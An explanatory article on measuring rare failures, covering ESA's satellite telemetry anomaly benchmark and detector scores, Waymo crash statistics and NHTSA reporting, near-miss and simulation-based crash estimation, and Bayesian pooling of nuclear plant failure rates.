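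Most automatic alarms in control rooms only check whether a reading has left a fixed range or matches a known pattern. Engineers find subtler anomalies by eye, among up to thousands of channels, each carrying the readings of one sensor or status flag. Serious anomalies are also rare. A study of seven spacecraft found fewer than 200 critical anomalies in over a decade (cited in Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey, 2026, *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*).

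### From reports to labels

ESA's control centre in Darmstadt keeps its reports in a database called the Anomaly Report Tracking System. In *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) explain that these reports were not usable as labels because they usually gave only an approximate time range and a small fraction of the affected channels, and because engineers often did not report anomalies they already knew well. Such reports are sensible for people who can look up the rest, but a detector trained on them would learn unreported anomalies as normal behaviour and normal readings inside the approximate time ranges as anomalies.

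The team first asked engineers which missions had suffered anomalies that fixed limits failed to catch, and chose three satellites with different purposes and orbits. They used the anomaly reports to help pick continuous stretches of telemetry to study. Engineers proposed the most important channels and commands, then worked with machine-learning researchers to mark the anomalies by hand on plots of the signals. They labelled each channel separately because one anomaly can affect channels differently. They took the most care over start times, and end times are less accurate because it is often hard to tell when a long anomaly is over.

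Because the reports were incomplete, the machine-learning researchers also read through the whole signal, including periods with no report. They ran several detectors over it to find overlooked anomalies, and repeated the process several times, adding channels as they went. One event they added this way, which the engineers had missed, lasted just over 24 hours and came from a temporary change in operating conditions. On three days in the first mission's record, many detectors flagged small gaps caused by rapid changes in the sampling rate. The team left those days unlabelled because such changes are expected in telemetry.

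If both the people and the detectors used to complete the labels missed an anomaly, it is still labelled as normal, so a better detector that finds it will be scored as raising a false alarm. The labels may also favour new detectors that resemble the ones used to complete them. Kotowski and colleagues accept that some labels are wrong and invite corrections. On a project page for its earlier satellite work, ESA describes compiling lists of anomalies as slow and dependent on who does it.

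### What a log has to record

Most of this work supplied information that the reports lacked, so the finished files are a fair guide to what a log should contain. The label file has one row for each disturbed stretch of each channel, with its start time, end time and event number. The event number links disturbances that have the same cause but are separated by normal readings. Without it, ten short disturbances in a satellite's orientation from one cause would count as ten anomalies, and a detector that caught them would be credited with ten successes. A second file gives the class of each event, such as a reset or a power drop, and whether operators should be alerted to it.

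A log also has to include familiar anomalies and planned operations, which operators have little reason to write up. For the second mission, engineers supplied a mission plan with the times of special operations, which the team used to recognise normal events. The times rarely matched the telemetry exactly, because an operation affects different channels at different moments. The next section explains why the log should also include the commands sent to the satellite.

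Unlike an accident database, the dataset includes the long normal periods between events, and it can be used to train a detector. It can't be used to estimate how often an ESA satellite has an anomaly, because ESA chose missions that were known to have difficult anomalies and rescaled each mission's timeline by an undisclosed factor to protect confidential details.

Kotowski and colleagues recommend a standardised reporting system designed with machine learning in mind. When ESA announced the dataset, it said it hoped the work would lead to a larger repository of anomalies. If engineers recorded the affected channels and exact start times while investigating each anomaly, others wouldn't have to reconstruct these details years later.

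### Manoeuvres that look like faults

The first two missions supplied over 1.5 billion data points, which yielded 844 labelled events. Of these, 148 were anomalies and 690 were what ESA calls rare nominal events, meaning unusual changes that were expected or planned. (The counts for the separate missions add up to 149 and 691.) The full dataset, with the third mission, breaks down like this:

| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 |
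|---|---|---|---|
| Channels monitored for anomalies | 58 | 47 | 24 |
| Anomalies | 118 | 31 | 8 |
| Rare normal events | 78 | 613 | 25 |
| Communication gaps | 4 | 0 | 397 |
| Stretches of invalid data | 0 | 0 | 156 |
| All labelled events | 200 | 644 | 586 |

Rare normal events include manoeuvres, calibrations and eclipses. A manoeuvre can depart from usual behaviour as much as a fault does, and engineers often can't distinguish the two from the readings alone. For example, a reset is a normal event if engineers commanded it but an anomaly otherwise. In Mission 2, an uncommanded anomaly occurs immediately before a similar-looking commanded event.

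A detector therefore needs to know which commands the satellite received. Mission 1 has 698 types of command and nearly 1.6 million executions, most of them irrelevant to any labelled event. The team narrowed the list to 11 types for Mission 1 and 4 for Mission 2, mainly by dropping commands that occurred fewer than three times in the training data or never in the test data. But some of the hardest events follow rare commands, and one in Mission 1 followed a command that was executed only once. A model can't learn a command's effect without examples of it. Commands also don't help with eclipses, because commands don't cause them.

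ESA's engineers would accept a false alarm the first time a new kind of normal event occurs, as long as the detector doesn't repeat it. The detector would have to learn from that one example after an engineer marks the alarm as false. None of the 20 algorithms the team shortlisted could explicitly do this. The benchmark therefore treats rare normal events as events to detect, along with anomalies, although operators don't want alarms for them.

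The team left Mission 3 out of the benchmark, even though it has about as many data points as each of the others. Its eight anomalies are trivial to detect and too few to measure a miss rate, so a good score would be weak evidence of a detector's ability. Nearly all of the mission's other labels mark missing or corrupted data. The mission also has no record of commands, which a detector could otherwise use to tell a planned reset from an unplanned one.

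### The first benchmark results

Kotowski and colleagues trained detectors on the first half of each mission and tested them on the second, so that no detector learned from the future. An event counts as detected if an alarm overlaps any part of it. On its own, this rule would give a perfect score to one alarm lasting the whole mission, which overlaps every event and leaves no separate false alarm to count. The benchmark therefore corrects the precision:

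corrected precision = TP / (TP + FP) × (1 − t/N),

where TP is the number of detected events, FP the number of false alarms, t the total duration of false alarms and N the total duration of normal data. It then combines corrected precision with recall in an F-score with β = 0.5, which favours precision. Operators asked for this because false alarms take time to investigate and discourage them from using the system.

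With all channels included, the best scores in 2024 were 0.061 for Mission 1 and 0.241 for Mission 2. The Mission 1 score came from a version of Telemanom, a NASA neural network that forecasts each channel and flags large forecasting errors. It detected 87% of events, but its corrected precision was only 5%. The Mission 2 score came from a rule that flags any reading more than five standard deviations from a channel's normal average. In a later version of the paper, *European Space Agency Dataset and Benchmark for Real-World Anomaly Detection*, Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues report a score of only 0.064 for the same rule, and the best Mission 2 score falls to 0.079. They conclude that the algorithms they tested are not yet suitable for deployment.

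One reason for the low scores is the number of channels. Suppose each channel gives a false alarm on one day in a hundred, independently of the others. Operators would get a false alarm on about 6% of days with six channels, and on 44% of days with 58. Scores were much higher on the benchmark's small subsets, which have six channels for Mission 1 and eleven for Mission 2.

The subset scores depend heavily on counting normal events as detections. On the Mission 2 subset, a windowed isolation forest, a simple method that looks for readings that are easy to separate from the rest, scored 0.949. It detected 94% of the events but none of the anomalies, of which there were only four in the test data by the paper's count. On the Mission 1 subset, the modified Telemanom caught 25 of the 29 anomalies with almost no false alarms, but scored only 0.786 because it didn't flag most of the normal events.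 Scored on anomalies alone, it reached 0.968, and operators would surely prefer it to the isolation forest.

### Whether labels help

A smaller dataset suggests that labels improve detection a great deal. Researchers used OPS-SAT, a small ESA satellite, to test software in orbit from December 2019 until May 2024. In *The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry*, Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues (2024) published 2,123 short segments from nine of the satellite's channels, 434 of them anomalous. Three spacecraft engineers first selected the anomalies, two machine-learning experts revised the selection, and the engineers reviewed the result.

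The best detector trained with these labels, a neural network, caught 105 of the 113 anomalous segments in the test set and gave 4 false alarms on the 416 normal ones. The best detector trained without labels caught only 65. Even the methods without labels had some help, because the researchers set them up using the approximate share of anomalous segments, about 20%.

Both results depend on how Ruszczak and colleagues built the dataset. Engineers picked the segments they found most interesting, so the dataset's 20% share of anomalies does not represent ordinary telemetry. If only 1% of segments were anomalous, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, the neural network's precision would fall from 96% to about 49%. The researchers also split the segments randomly between training and testing, which can make the test easier than detecting anomalies in data from a new period, especially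 for a model that learns from labelled examples, which newly launched satellites lack.

Labels helped less in one comparison on the ESA data, where the test period comes after the training period. Goetze and colleagues tested three approaches on the six-channel subset of Mission 1. A classifier trained on labelled anomalies scored 0.724 and caught 37% of events. Classifiers that worked on telemetry converted into images scored lower, at 0.486, but caught 43%. A forecasting network, which learns normal behaviour and flags departures from it, scored 0.927 and caught 72%. Goetze and colleagues suggest that the first classifier had too little context beyond its fixed time window. The later anomalies may also have differed too much from the earlier ones.

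They then shrank the forecasting network until it needed 59 kilobytes of working memory, under half a percent of what a typical small satellite has. The smaller network still scored 0.888, though it caught fewer events (62%). A detector this small could raise an alarm on board while the satellite is out of contact with the ground. These scores are for six channels and may not hold for all 58, since the earlier scores dropped between subsets and full sets.

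In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026) used labels and all the channels. Their best scores were 0.781 for Mission 1 and 0.279 for Mission 2, far above the 2024 results, but they did not apply the correction for the duration of false alarms. They also report 98% accuracy for the best Mission 1 detector, although by their own definition, which counts events, its precision and recall would give 56%. They may have counted moments in time instead, in which case a few long events could dominate the scores.

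### Starting in the second month without labels

A new satellite has no anomaly reports to label and little telemetry. In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (September 2026), Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues train a detector on one month of unlabelled telemetry, run it on the next month, and then retrain it. The detector can raise alarms from the second month of a mission. They first discard extreme readings from the training month, since it may contain anomalies. They set the alarm threshold by using extreme value theory to model the top 2% of the detector's anomaly scores, and merge alarms less than six hours apart.

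The method scored 0.700 on Mission 1 and 0.698 on Mission 2, but these results are not directly comparable with the earlier scores of 0.061 and 0.241 because the tests differed. The original benchmark trained a detector once and tested it on only the second half of each mission, while Alcarria and colleagues retrained every month and tested nearly the whole mission. Mission 1 has a dense cluster of events in its first year, mostly of one class, and the method's running score was above 0.9 in that period, then settled between 0.7 and 0.8. The original benchmark used that year for training, so those events did not count towards its detectors' scores. Merging alarms also reduces the number of false alarms.

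The paper also compares its results with the subset scores of 0.786 and 0.949, which it attributes to supervised methods, but Kotowski and colleagues class Telemanom as semi-supervised and the isolation forest as unsupervised. An industrial system that was also trained without labels is a closer comparison. Alcarria and colleagues quote its scores as 0.424 on Mission 1 and 0.882 on Mission 2. The new method scores much higher than this on Mission 1 and lower on Mission 2, although the industrial system had a fixed training period.

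An operator would worry more about the false alarms on Mission 2 than the score suggests. The detector flagged about 20% of the normal time on that mission, compared with 2% on Mission 1. The target was for 1% of scores to exceed the threshold, but Alcarria and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate. If one month differs from the last, many normal readings can exceed a threshold fitted to the earlier month. The method also limits each monthly change in the threshold to 5%, which prevents sudden jumps but slows the response to a real change.

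Monthly retraining could also hide slow faults. If a component degrades over a year, each month's readings may look normal compared with the month before. Neither score measures how often this happens.

The method also relies partly on labels. When Alcarria and colleagues converted the telemetry to evenly spaced readings, they used the labels to keep short events from disappearing, as ESA had done, and an operator without labels can't do this. They also needed the labels, which the ESA team had spent so long producing, to calculate either score.

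### Different spacecraft, different detectors

Alcarria and colleagues used different detectors on the two missions, after first comparing the telemetry statistically. The energy distance between the missions, which is zero only if two sets of readings have the same distribution, was 4.33. None of 200 random shuffles of the mission labels gave a larger value. Average variability, measured as each channel's standard deviation divided by its mean, was 0.13 in Mission 1 and 1.27 in Mission 2. Mission 2's readings also fell into clearer clusters, which suggests distinct modes of operation.

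For the steadier Mission 1, they chose a neural network that compresses a stretch of telemetry and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction indicates an anomaly, even if each reading is within its usual range. For Mission 2, they grouped readings into clusters and flagged those far from any cluster or in a sparse area. A single general-purpose detector performed poorly in preliminary trials.

The measured differences call for some caution. The comparison treats all of Mission 1's channels as common to Mission 2, but ESA lists only three subsystems that the two satellites share, so part of the difference may come from comparing unrelated quantities. ESA also rescaled the readings to run from 0 to 1 within each group of channels, which affects a measure that divides by the mean.

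Results from the other studies support the main point, because the ranking of detectors changes with the mission. Each detector in this table was trained separately on each mission, using all channels:

| Detector | Source | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Telemanom | Kotowski and colleagues | 0.061 | 0.071 |
| Five-standard-deviation rule | Kotowski and colleagues | 0.003 | 0.241, later 0.064 |
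| Graph attention network | Nguyen and colleagues | 0.781 | 0.172 |
| Multiscale convolutional network | Nguyen and colleagues | 0.597 | 0.279 |

The graph attention network, which learns how strongly channels influence one another, was the best of Nguyen and colleagues' detectors on Mission 1 but the worst of their three neural networks on Mission 2. Telemanom has trouble with Mission 2 because the signals have no clear rhythm and many changes follow commands, which can't be predicted from past readings. An engineer who picked a detector for a new satellite by its score on an old one could easily pick the wrong type, even without reusing what it had learned from the old satellite.

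Alcarria and colleagues chose the two detectors after analysing both complete missions, including years of data that an operator wouldn't yet have. This also weakens the claim that the September method is ready in the second month. They propose starting a real mission with a general-purpose detector and choosing a better one once enough data has accumulated. But the detectors that did poorly in their trials were the general-purpose ones, and the team did not test how many months of data are needed to choose a better one.

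None of these studies trained a detector on one mission and ran it on the other, so nobody has measured how much performance such a transfer would lose. ESA kept the names of subsystems and physical units consistent across missions to make this kind of experiment possible. Researchers could train a detector on the three subsystems that Mission 1 shares with Mission 2, run it on Mission 2, and compare it with one trained only on Mission 2's first months. Mission 2 has only 31 anomalies, so the experiment could reveal a large loss or gain but probably not a small one.

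## Automated cars: near misses and simulated crashes

A driverless taxi company collects data every day from a fleet of similar cars, whereas a satellite operator may have only one satellite of a given design. Even so, the cars' death rate is hard to measure, because US traffic kills only about one person per 92 million miles. In their 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers.

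Kalra and Paddock used the calculation behind the 3/n rule, treating each mile as a trial. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. This is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate of the same size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles, and the same fleet would need 400 years. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, at least for deaths and injuries.

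### What 271 million driverless miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly RAND's figure. The company publishes its crashes in five US cities alongside an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published differences and percentages imply these counts:

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
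|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals here are calculated from the counts with the exact Poisson method, treating the human rate as known. Chance no longer plausibly explains the difference for any of the three outcomes. The serious-injury count could still rise, because Waymo leaves out cases until it has the police report.

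Waymo includes deaths in the first row but doesn't report them separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. *Rise of the machines*, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, on non-freeway roads in the urban areas where Waymo operated. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. If Waymo had been in two, the 95% upper limit on its expected number would be 7.2, so the result would not rule out a rate as high as the human one.

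The IIHS study covers about 50 million driverless miles that Waymo drove from 2021 to 2024. It found 64 crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The study had only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, so the rate for those could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times it. Waymo's newer figures include enough data to compare injury crashes with cyclists, with 9 recorded and 65 expected. There is still too little data on head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, with 9 recorded and 13 expected.

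The estimated reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark, and the published intervals don't include this uncertainty. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be denser and have more crashes. Both adjustments are reasonable, but together they raise the estimated reduction from 47% to 90%.

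Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crash sample were empty, which also complicates the comparison because fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard. The similar reductions for airbags and injuries support Waymo's reply, although they don't rule out a smaller effect on serious injuries.

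### What companies have to report

Most of the crash data comes from an order by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, requires named companies to report certain crashes on public roads if the automated system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. They must report within five days if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or led to a tow, or if a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist was hit. Less severe crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, and in some cases when it is lower. A car can count as involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if its braking contributed to a collision between two other cars. The reporting requirement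 lasts three years.

The reporting rules are looser for driver-assistance systems, which a human has to supervise. A crash doesn't have to be reported just because a car was towed, and the manufacturer may never learn of a crash in a privately owned car that sends it little data. A company whose cars send more data can therefore appear to have more crashes.

The order's most serious gap is its lack of exposure data. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues also had crash reports from Cruise, Zoox and others, but could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo.

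The records also need a lot of cleaning. Before June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, including one case in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Teoh and colleagues found that their 1,692 records described 977 separate incidents. They removed about a quarter of the incidents because they weren't real crashes, happened off public roads or occurred under manual driving. They judged only 22% of the remaining 736 serious enough that a person would or might have reported them to the police. Those judgements are subjective, and the researchers call the method unsustainable as fleets grow.

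Companies fill in some fields differently. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that Waymo entered "none" as the operator of a driverless car, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected "none" to find driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024 would get 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. Tows are also a misleading sign of damage. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was towed, although the automated car was usually the stationary one that was hit. Jang attributes this to fleets collecting any car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage.

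The written descriptions fill some gaps, but the companies write them. At least 20 of 112 descriptions of crashes in which an airbag deployed didn't mention the airbag. Jang used a language model to code the descriptions. Of 26 crashes where the recorded contact points showed the automated car striking the other vehicle, the model coded only seven that way. A risk model trained on these texts could learn the companies' version of who hit whom.

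### Near misses and time to collision

The order covers crashes, so near misses do not appear in its records. A car's own sensors can detect them, but researchers also need a measure of how close each one was. A common one is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present course and speed. For one car following another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. If the gap is 20 metres and the rear car is 10 metres per second faster, the time to collision is 2 seconds.

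A crash is an encounter in which this time reaches zero. An analyst can therefore collect the lowest value from each encounter, keep those below some threshold and use extreme value theory to extrapolate how often the time would reach zero. Suppose that, per million miles, a fleet has 1,000 encounters in which the time falls below a threshold of 1.5 seconds, by 0.15 seconds on average. If the tail is exponential, the share of these encounters that end in a crash is e^(−1.5/0.15), or about 1 in 22,000, which gives 0.045 crashes per million miles. If the average is 0.20 seconds instead, the estimate is 0.55, twelve times as many.

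Time to collision also misses some dangers. A car following two metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, but will hit it if the front car brakes hard. For crossing traffic, researchers often measure the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and the other arriving there.

The extrapolation is valid only if near misses and crashes have the same causes. A car might usually brake a little late but occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian at all. The late braking would produce hundreds of near misses, but the detection failures would produce hardly any, because the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian it hasn't detected. Improving the braking would therefore reduce the predicted crash rate without fixing the detection failures, which are the worse hazard.

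Published crash counts allow a rough test of a similar premise, that less severe events predict more severe ones. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers has 58 serious-injury crashes for every 437 with an airbag deployment. Applying this ratio to Waymo's 80 airbag crashes predicts about 11 serious-injury crashes, but there were three. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Empty cars may explain part of it, but the mix of crashes also differs. Crashes between vehicles at intersections make up 55% of airbag crashes for human drivers and 15% for Waymo, while rear-end crashes make up 13% and 43%. A ratio estimated from human drivers does not fit a fleet with a different mix of crashes. It overestimated Waymo's serious-injury crashes, but it could underestimate another company's.

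The mix of crash types also affects what to measure. Among the two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS sample, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front in two, and the vehicle behind ran into them in 13. An analyst would learn little about the more common type from time to collision with the car ahead, and would also need to measure the gap to the vehicle behind. The outcome in those crashes depends largely on a human driver.

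### Simulating dangerous situations more often

A simulator can create crashes without hurting anyone, but a faithful simulation of ordinary traffic consists almost entirely of uneventful driving. With importance weighting, the analyst makes dangerous situations more frequent in the simulator than on the road, then gives the results from those situations a smaller weight to compensate. If a situation has probability p on the road and q in the simulator, each run that contains it gets the weight p/q.

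Suppose that on one approach in 10,000 the car ahead brakes hard, and that the tested car crashes in 2% of these cases and never otherwise. The true crash probability is 2 in a million approaches. Simulating ordinary traffic would take 5 million runs to produce ten crashes on average. If the simulator instead makes the car ahead brake hard in half of all runs, 1,000 runs contain about 500 hard stops and ten crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is

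10 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.000002,

which is again 2 in a million, from one five-thousandth of the runs.

The weights correct for how often the simulator creates a situation, but not for situations it never creates. Suppose a pedestrian also steps out from behind a van on one approach in 100,000, and the car hits them 10% of the time. The true crash probability is then 3 in a million, but a simulator without such pedestrians will return 2 in a million however many runs it makes. The estimate also depends on p being accurate. If drivers brake hard twice as often as the analyst thinks, the true risk from hard braking is double the estimate.

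Real traffic is harder to weight than this example because every manoeuvre by every surrounding car has its own probability. The weights multiply over a drive, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated surrounding cars to decide when to make a dangerous manoeuvre. They removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up those that affected safety. They then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, adding simulated traffic by augmented reality. The method needed between a thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of the testing that ordinary traffic would require. Applied to RAND's 275 million miles, that would leave between 2,750 and 275,000 miles, provided that the simulated traffic includes the crashes that matter at realistic frequencies.

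It is hard to check whether simulated traffic is that realistic. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that ran about 6,000 tests of the route-planning part of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The tested car crashed once per 240 miles, which the paper reports as about 2,000 times the human rate. That ratio appears too high, because its human figure, 1.86 per million miles, matches the national number of crashes per mile. A single tested car's rate should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile, which is higher because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo gives that number as 3.3 per million, which would make the ratio about 1,300.

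The larger problem is that the paper treats the result as validating the simulator's ability to estimate crash rates, without comparing that result with Autoware's crash rate on real roads. The simulator gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings, so perception errors caused none of the crashes. Either the planner drives very poorly in traffic or the simulated traffic is more dangerous than real traffic, and the crash rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

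Another approach starts from real crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Using real crashes removes the doubt about whether such situations occur. But the method covers only situations in which humans crashed, so it cannot reveal crashes that only the software would cause.

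### Predicting how close a state is to failure

The methods so far estimate a crash rate for a whole system. A model can also estimate the danger at a particular moment, so that a car could slow down or a simulator could concentrate on dangerous moments. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (2024) calls this danger criticality and defines it as the probability of a safety-critical event within a given time from the current state. Existing models tend to either raise too many alarms or miss real events, because so few of their training examples are critical.

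The proposed solution is to train in stages, with critical events making up a larger share of the data at each stage. In a simplified example, 100 of a million recorded states lead to failure. A first model discards states that are clearly safe, keeping 99 of the critical states and 1% of the others, which raises the critical share from 0.01% to about 1%. A second model trains only on the remaining states and has to make finer distinctions. If it does equally well, it keeps 98 critical states and about 100 others, so critical states make up almost half of the remaining data.

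Two things limit the gain. The second model cannot recover any critical state that the first discards, so the early stages must have very high recall. The second model's task is also harder, because the normal states it receives are the ones that most resemble failures. The data still contain only about 100 failures.

The study tested its method on two standard simulated control tasks, landing a spacecraft on the moon and making a two-legged robot walk, and reports more accurate predictions than traditional approaches. In both tasks, researchers can let the system fail as often as they like. A car company has three serious crashes in 271 million miles, so it would have to train such a model mostly on simulated crashes, which have the problems described above. Neither task involves other people, whose behaviour causes much of the danger on a road.

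### New software, new cars and new cities

All of Waymo's figures combine miles from many software releases, and each release changes how the cars drive. RAND's calculation assumes that the chance of a death per mile stays constant so, read strictly, the mile count would restart at zero with every release. Waymo argues that splitting the miles would leave too few in each group for a statistical comparison, and that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown. It also points out that safety researchers routinely pool data on several manufacturers' emergency braking systems to measure the technology's overall effect.

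The last reason is weaker than the others. A pooled study of emergency braking estimates an average effect, so one manufacturer's faulty update would barely change it. Waymo accepts that the safety of a new release is a separate question. It addresses this with internal tests and a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable). It then uses the crash record to check whether the process worked. Reporting to NHTSA does not settle the question either, because the agency collects reports mainly to find defects.

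Waymo now drives enough to judge a software release on its own record for some outcomes. The company had passed 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), so it drove up to 51 million in the following three months. About 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash would show that a new release has fewer such crashes than human drivers. The fleet would drive that far in roughly four weeks if every car used the release. The same test for fatal crashes would take about 136 million miles, or eight months, and the software might well have changed again by then.

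Outside researchers would have trouble doing this analysis because companies may ask NHTSA to keep the software version confidential, and Waymo publishes its miles by city, not by version. A new vehicle model also complicates the analysis. Different sensors or brakes may change the risk, and a different airbag system could change the count of airbag crashes even if the driving stayed the same.

Comparing cities tests transfer more directly. Waymo had about 0.30 airbag crashes per million miles across its four older cities combined. At that rate, it would have had 2.6 in the 8.6 million miles it has driven in Atlanta, and it had two. Human drivers would have had about 24, so the earlier record was a good guide to the new city. Atlanta's record is too short to support a conclusion about serious injuries. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes there, but human drivers would have had only about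 1.9, and a fleet no safer than them would have a 15% chance of having none.

Insurers have to set a price before a city has much of a record. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applies a standard insurance method that averages each city's own crash rate with the rate for all cities. The city's own rate gets the weight

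Z = w / (w + K),

where w is the miles driven there. K is large when cities differ little from one another or when their own records are noisy. For Waymo's reported crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, K comes to about 56 million miles, so a city's own record counts for half of its estimate only after that distance:

| City | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Weight | Combined estimate |
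|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

Austin's high rate is probably due to an underestimate of the miles driven there. Jang divided the miles among cities by their shares of all driving up to December 2025, which assigns too few miles to a city where the fleet was growing fast. Waymo's figures imply that its cars drove about 10 million miles in Austin in the first half of 2026. Austin's low weight limits the effect of this error by pulling the estimate most of the way back to the average.

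For cities with no record, Jang uses a model that gives more weight to data from cities with similar roads, population and crash history. In tests on left-out cities, it predicted no better than a model that ignored similarity, though both did far better than assuming one rate everywhere. Jang's simulations suggest that about twelve cities would be needed to detect a benefit from using similarity. The prediction intervals for new cities are also very wide. For Miami, the 95% interval runs from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles.

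The middle of that range, 0.68, is well below the rate in any of the four cities. The model appears to use an average software version for Miami, although its estimated crash rate for the version responsible for most of the recorded crashes is about six times the typical rate. That estimate is doubtful without published mileage for each version.

Simulation results can carry over to a new city more easily if only the frequency of known situations changes. In the braking example, if drivers in the new city brake hard twice as often, the analyst doubles the weights and gets 4 in a million without rerunning any simulations. The National Academies similarly recommend dividing public datasets into scenarios so that developers can check a system's risk across a range of possible frequencies. Changing the weights does not help with a situation that the first city never had, such as snow. None of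 the cities in Waymo's figures gets much snow, so its crash record and human benchmark can't be used to compare its cars with human drivers on snowy roads.

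## Nuclear plants: adapting failure counts from one plant to another

A nuclear plant may run for years without a failure of a given type of pump, but the engineers who assess its risk still need a failure rate for that pump. In the United States, they start with the records of all the country's plants and use published rules to adapt the counts to their plant. They have long done this for valves and generators too. An insurer pricing driverless cars in a new city can do something similar by averaging the city's own crash rate with the rate elsewhere.

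### What US plants report

Idaho National Laboratory maintains failure databases for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The laboratory's analysts use the event reports that plant operators must send to the NRC, and the equipment failures that operators report to an industry system. That system was the Nuclear Plant Reliability Data System through 1996 and the Equipment Performance and Information Exchange from 1997.

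The right measure of exposure depends on the kind of failure. If a pump stops while running, analysts divide the number of failures by running hours. If a standby pump fails to start, they divide by demands, the number of times it was supposed to start. For example, if a crew tests a standby pump once a month and it fails to start once in ten years, it has failed once in 120 demands, which is poor for a safety system. Dividing by the 87,600 hours in ten years would make the pump look excellent.

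### Adding the industry's record to the plant's

Suppose a plant's pumps fail at a constant rate λ. The probability of x failures in T hours then follows a Poisson distribution, which is proportional to λ^x · e^(−λT). The rate varies from plant to plant, and analysts describe this variation with a gamma distribution, proportional to λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ), with mean a/b. This is the prior, the estimate before they look at the plant's own data. Multiplying the two expressions gives another gamma distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + T in place of b. The updated estimate, or posterior mean, is therefore

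(a + x) / (b + T).

The prior works like an earlier record of *a* failures in *b* hours, which the analyst adds to the plant's record. For example, an industry prior might be worth 2 failures in 1,000,000 hours, and a plant might have had 1 failure in 200,000 hours, or 5 per million. Pooling them gives 3 failures in 1,200,000 hours, or 2.5 per million. The plant's record gets a weight of *T*/(*T* + *b*), where *T* is the plant's hours, so its weight here is one-sixth. This is the insurers' formula with *b* in place of *K*.

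Pooling also reduces the uncertainty. The 90% interval for the plant's failure rate is 0.3 to 24 per million hours when estimated from one failure alone, and 0.7 to 5.2 with pooling.

The size of a and b matters as much as their ratio. Suppose the industry had recorded 200 failures in 100 million hours. An analyst who used that whole record as the prior would estimate 2.01 failures per million hours for the plant, and the plant's own failure would barely affect the estimate. This would be right only if every plant had the same failure rate. A prior worth 2 failures in 1 million hours has the same mean but allows plants to differ widely, with 90% of them between about 0.4 and 4.7 failures per million hours.

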